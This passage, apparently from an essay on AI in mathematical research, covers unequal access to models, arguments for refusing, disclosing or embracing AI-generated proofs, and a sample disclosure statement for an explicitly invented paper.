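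Access to models was another concern. Among 181 respondents with a paid or free subscription, who could choose more than one answer, 62% paid for one themselves, 23% had access through their university or department, 20% had it through an adviser or research group, and 12% got it free from an AI company. If committees keep rewarding output, students who can afford better models will have an advantage. One respondent feared that the job market would become a "class struggle" over access to the most powerful models.

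In written answers, respondents described problems that disclosure rules don't cover. One research group had agreed to use little AI on a problem and presented its progress to a visiting student. The student then gave the problem to a model and privately sent the group's leader the resulting proof. Authorship policies don't forbid this, and the student may have meant to help. Another respondent had written up several proofs that AI discovered. The papers looked good on a CV, but the respondent was not proud of them.

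One respondent wanted senior mathematicians to keep giving small projects to doctoral students even when a model could do them, because students learn from such projects and meet mentors through them. The same respondent suggested that journals refuse any paper whose author cannot submit a video lecture explaining it, a requirement similar to the STOC rule.

### Refusal, disclosure or wide adoption

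Weinreich argues that mathematicians should not use AI at all. In Weinreich's view, mathematicians value solving problems more than having the solutions, and a paper mainly certifies that its author has done the work and understood it, so a generated paper certifies nothing. Weinreich adds that people fully understand a proof only by writing it themselves, so reading a model's proof is not enough. Weinreich compares a mathematician who passes on AI-written explanations to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice will win one game or draw both without understanding either.

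Another argument is that governments will see little reason to pay mathematicians if universities can get papers by typing prompts. Weinreich rejects the assumption that everyone will have to use AI and points out that mathematicians control their own hiring, journals and prizes. Departments could reserve some posts for people who avoid AI and give more weight to AI-free papers in promotion. Journals could let anyone who demonstrates a complete understanding of a paper become one of its "co-owners", even after publication. About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich in response, and this led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September.

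This year's cases give some support to the claim about writing. Buckmaster could not use his own Euler proof until he had spent weeks rewriting it. But Guo and Xie also rewrote a proof that Pharos had found, so mathematicians can use a model and still do the writing themselves. Refusal is also hard to enforce. Nobody can reliably tell whether an author used a chatbot, so a department that favours AI-free papers gives people a reason to lie. A boycott by universities would not stop companies from solving problems with AI, though it might protect a part of the profession in which people still solve problems themselves.

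In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) want mathematicians to shape the technology instead. The five, who include Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, organised the Leiden workshop. They argue that AI is changing mathematics so fast that mathematicians have to reconsider its intellectual basis. They do not oppose automation, and one of them, Johan Commelin, directs the Mathlib Initiative. Liu cites their recommendations as an example of the middle position, that people should use AI transparently and responsibly.

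This position is the easiest to put into practice, and most of the new rules follow it. But disclosure alone doesn't change the incentives. A student can honestly report that a model found every proof and still be hired over someone who spent three years on one theorem, so the limits on submissions and on recent works may matter more than another disclosure form.

At the other end, Liu describes people who promote mathematics generated by AI without human involvement. Some believe AI has already superseded human mathematicians, so working by hand wastes time. Others take the milder view that human mathematics is too slow and that AI working alongside people will speed it up enormously. Still others regard journals' resistance to AI-generated work as discrimination. Liu calls these descriptions caricatures, but there is good evidence for the milder view, such as how quickly researchers extended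 OpenAI's quasi-Riemann theorem. Those who hold the stronger view overlook that people still have to decide which of several hundred results deserve attention.

Students have to decide whether to use AI models before the profession has agreed on rules. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) gives them advice that applies either way: to keep learning mathematics in the established ways, share ideas with others, organise with fellow students over working conditions, and consider how AI infrastructure affects land and the people who live on it.

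### A sample disclosure

Liu's notes include a short "Declaration of human usage and AI usage", which covers the writing, figures, references and ideas separately. In a research paper, the declaration should also cover how the proof came about, which readers want to know, and the funding. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid for First Proof, and that some of their money went to research grants for the referees who graded AI systems.

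In the statement below, two mathematicians, Okafor and Lindqvist, disprove a conjecture about colouring networks. The paper, the mathematicians, the model and the harness are all invented.

> Lindqvist chose the problem from a list of 12 open questions in a survey article. Between 3 and 20 October 2026 we gave all 12 to Model M, version 4.1, in the harness H, version 2.0, with web search switched on. We made 30 runs, which cost $2,900 in total, including $340 for this question. We accept the model's proofs for two questions, this one and Question 7. It gave wrong proofs for four others and no answer for the remaining six. Our first two runs on this question used only its statement, and both failed. Before the third, Okafor told the model to look for a counterexample among networks without triangles, because a computer search had suggested that one might exist. The model then found the counterexample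 and proved Theorem 1 with no further mathematical input. We found and proved the generalization, Theorem 2, ourselves. Okafor checked every step of both proofs, and each of us can explain them without AI. There is a Lean proof of Theorem 1 but not of Theorem 2. A colleague who is not an author confirmed that the Lean statement matches Theorem 1. We searched for earlier work by hand and with the model. Lemma 4 is a special case of a published theorem, which the model did not mention and we now cite. We do not know whether that theorem was in the model's training data. The model drafted the proof of Theorem 1 and we rewrote it. We take responsibility for every statement and reference. We have published all prompts and outputs, including those of the failed runs. The company that makes Model M gave us $2,000 in free credits and had no say in the paper.

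Theorem 1 belongs in class C on Feng and colleagues' scale because the model had failed without Okafor's hint. Without the sentence about the hint, a reader would probably think the counterexample was the model's own idea and choose class A. The first paragraph gives a success rate of two in twelve and a cost of $1,450 for each accepted proof, more than four times the $340 that the authors could have quoted alone.
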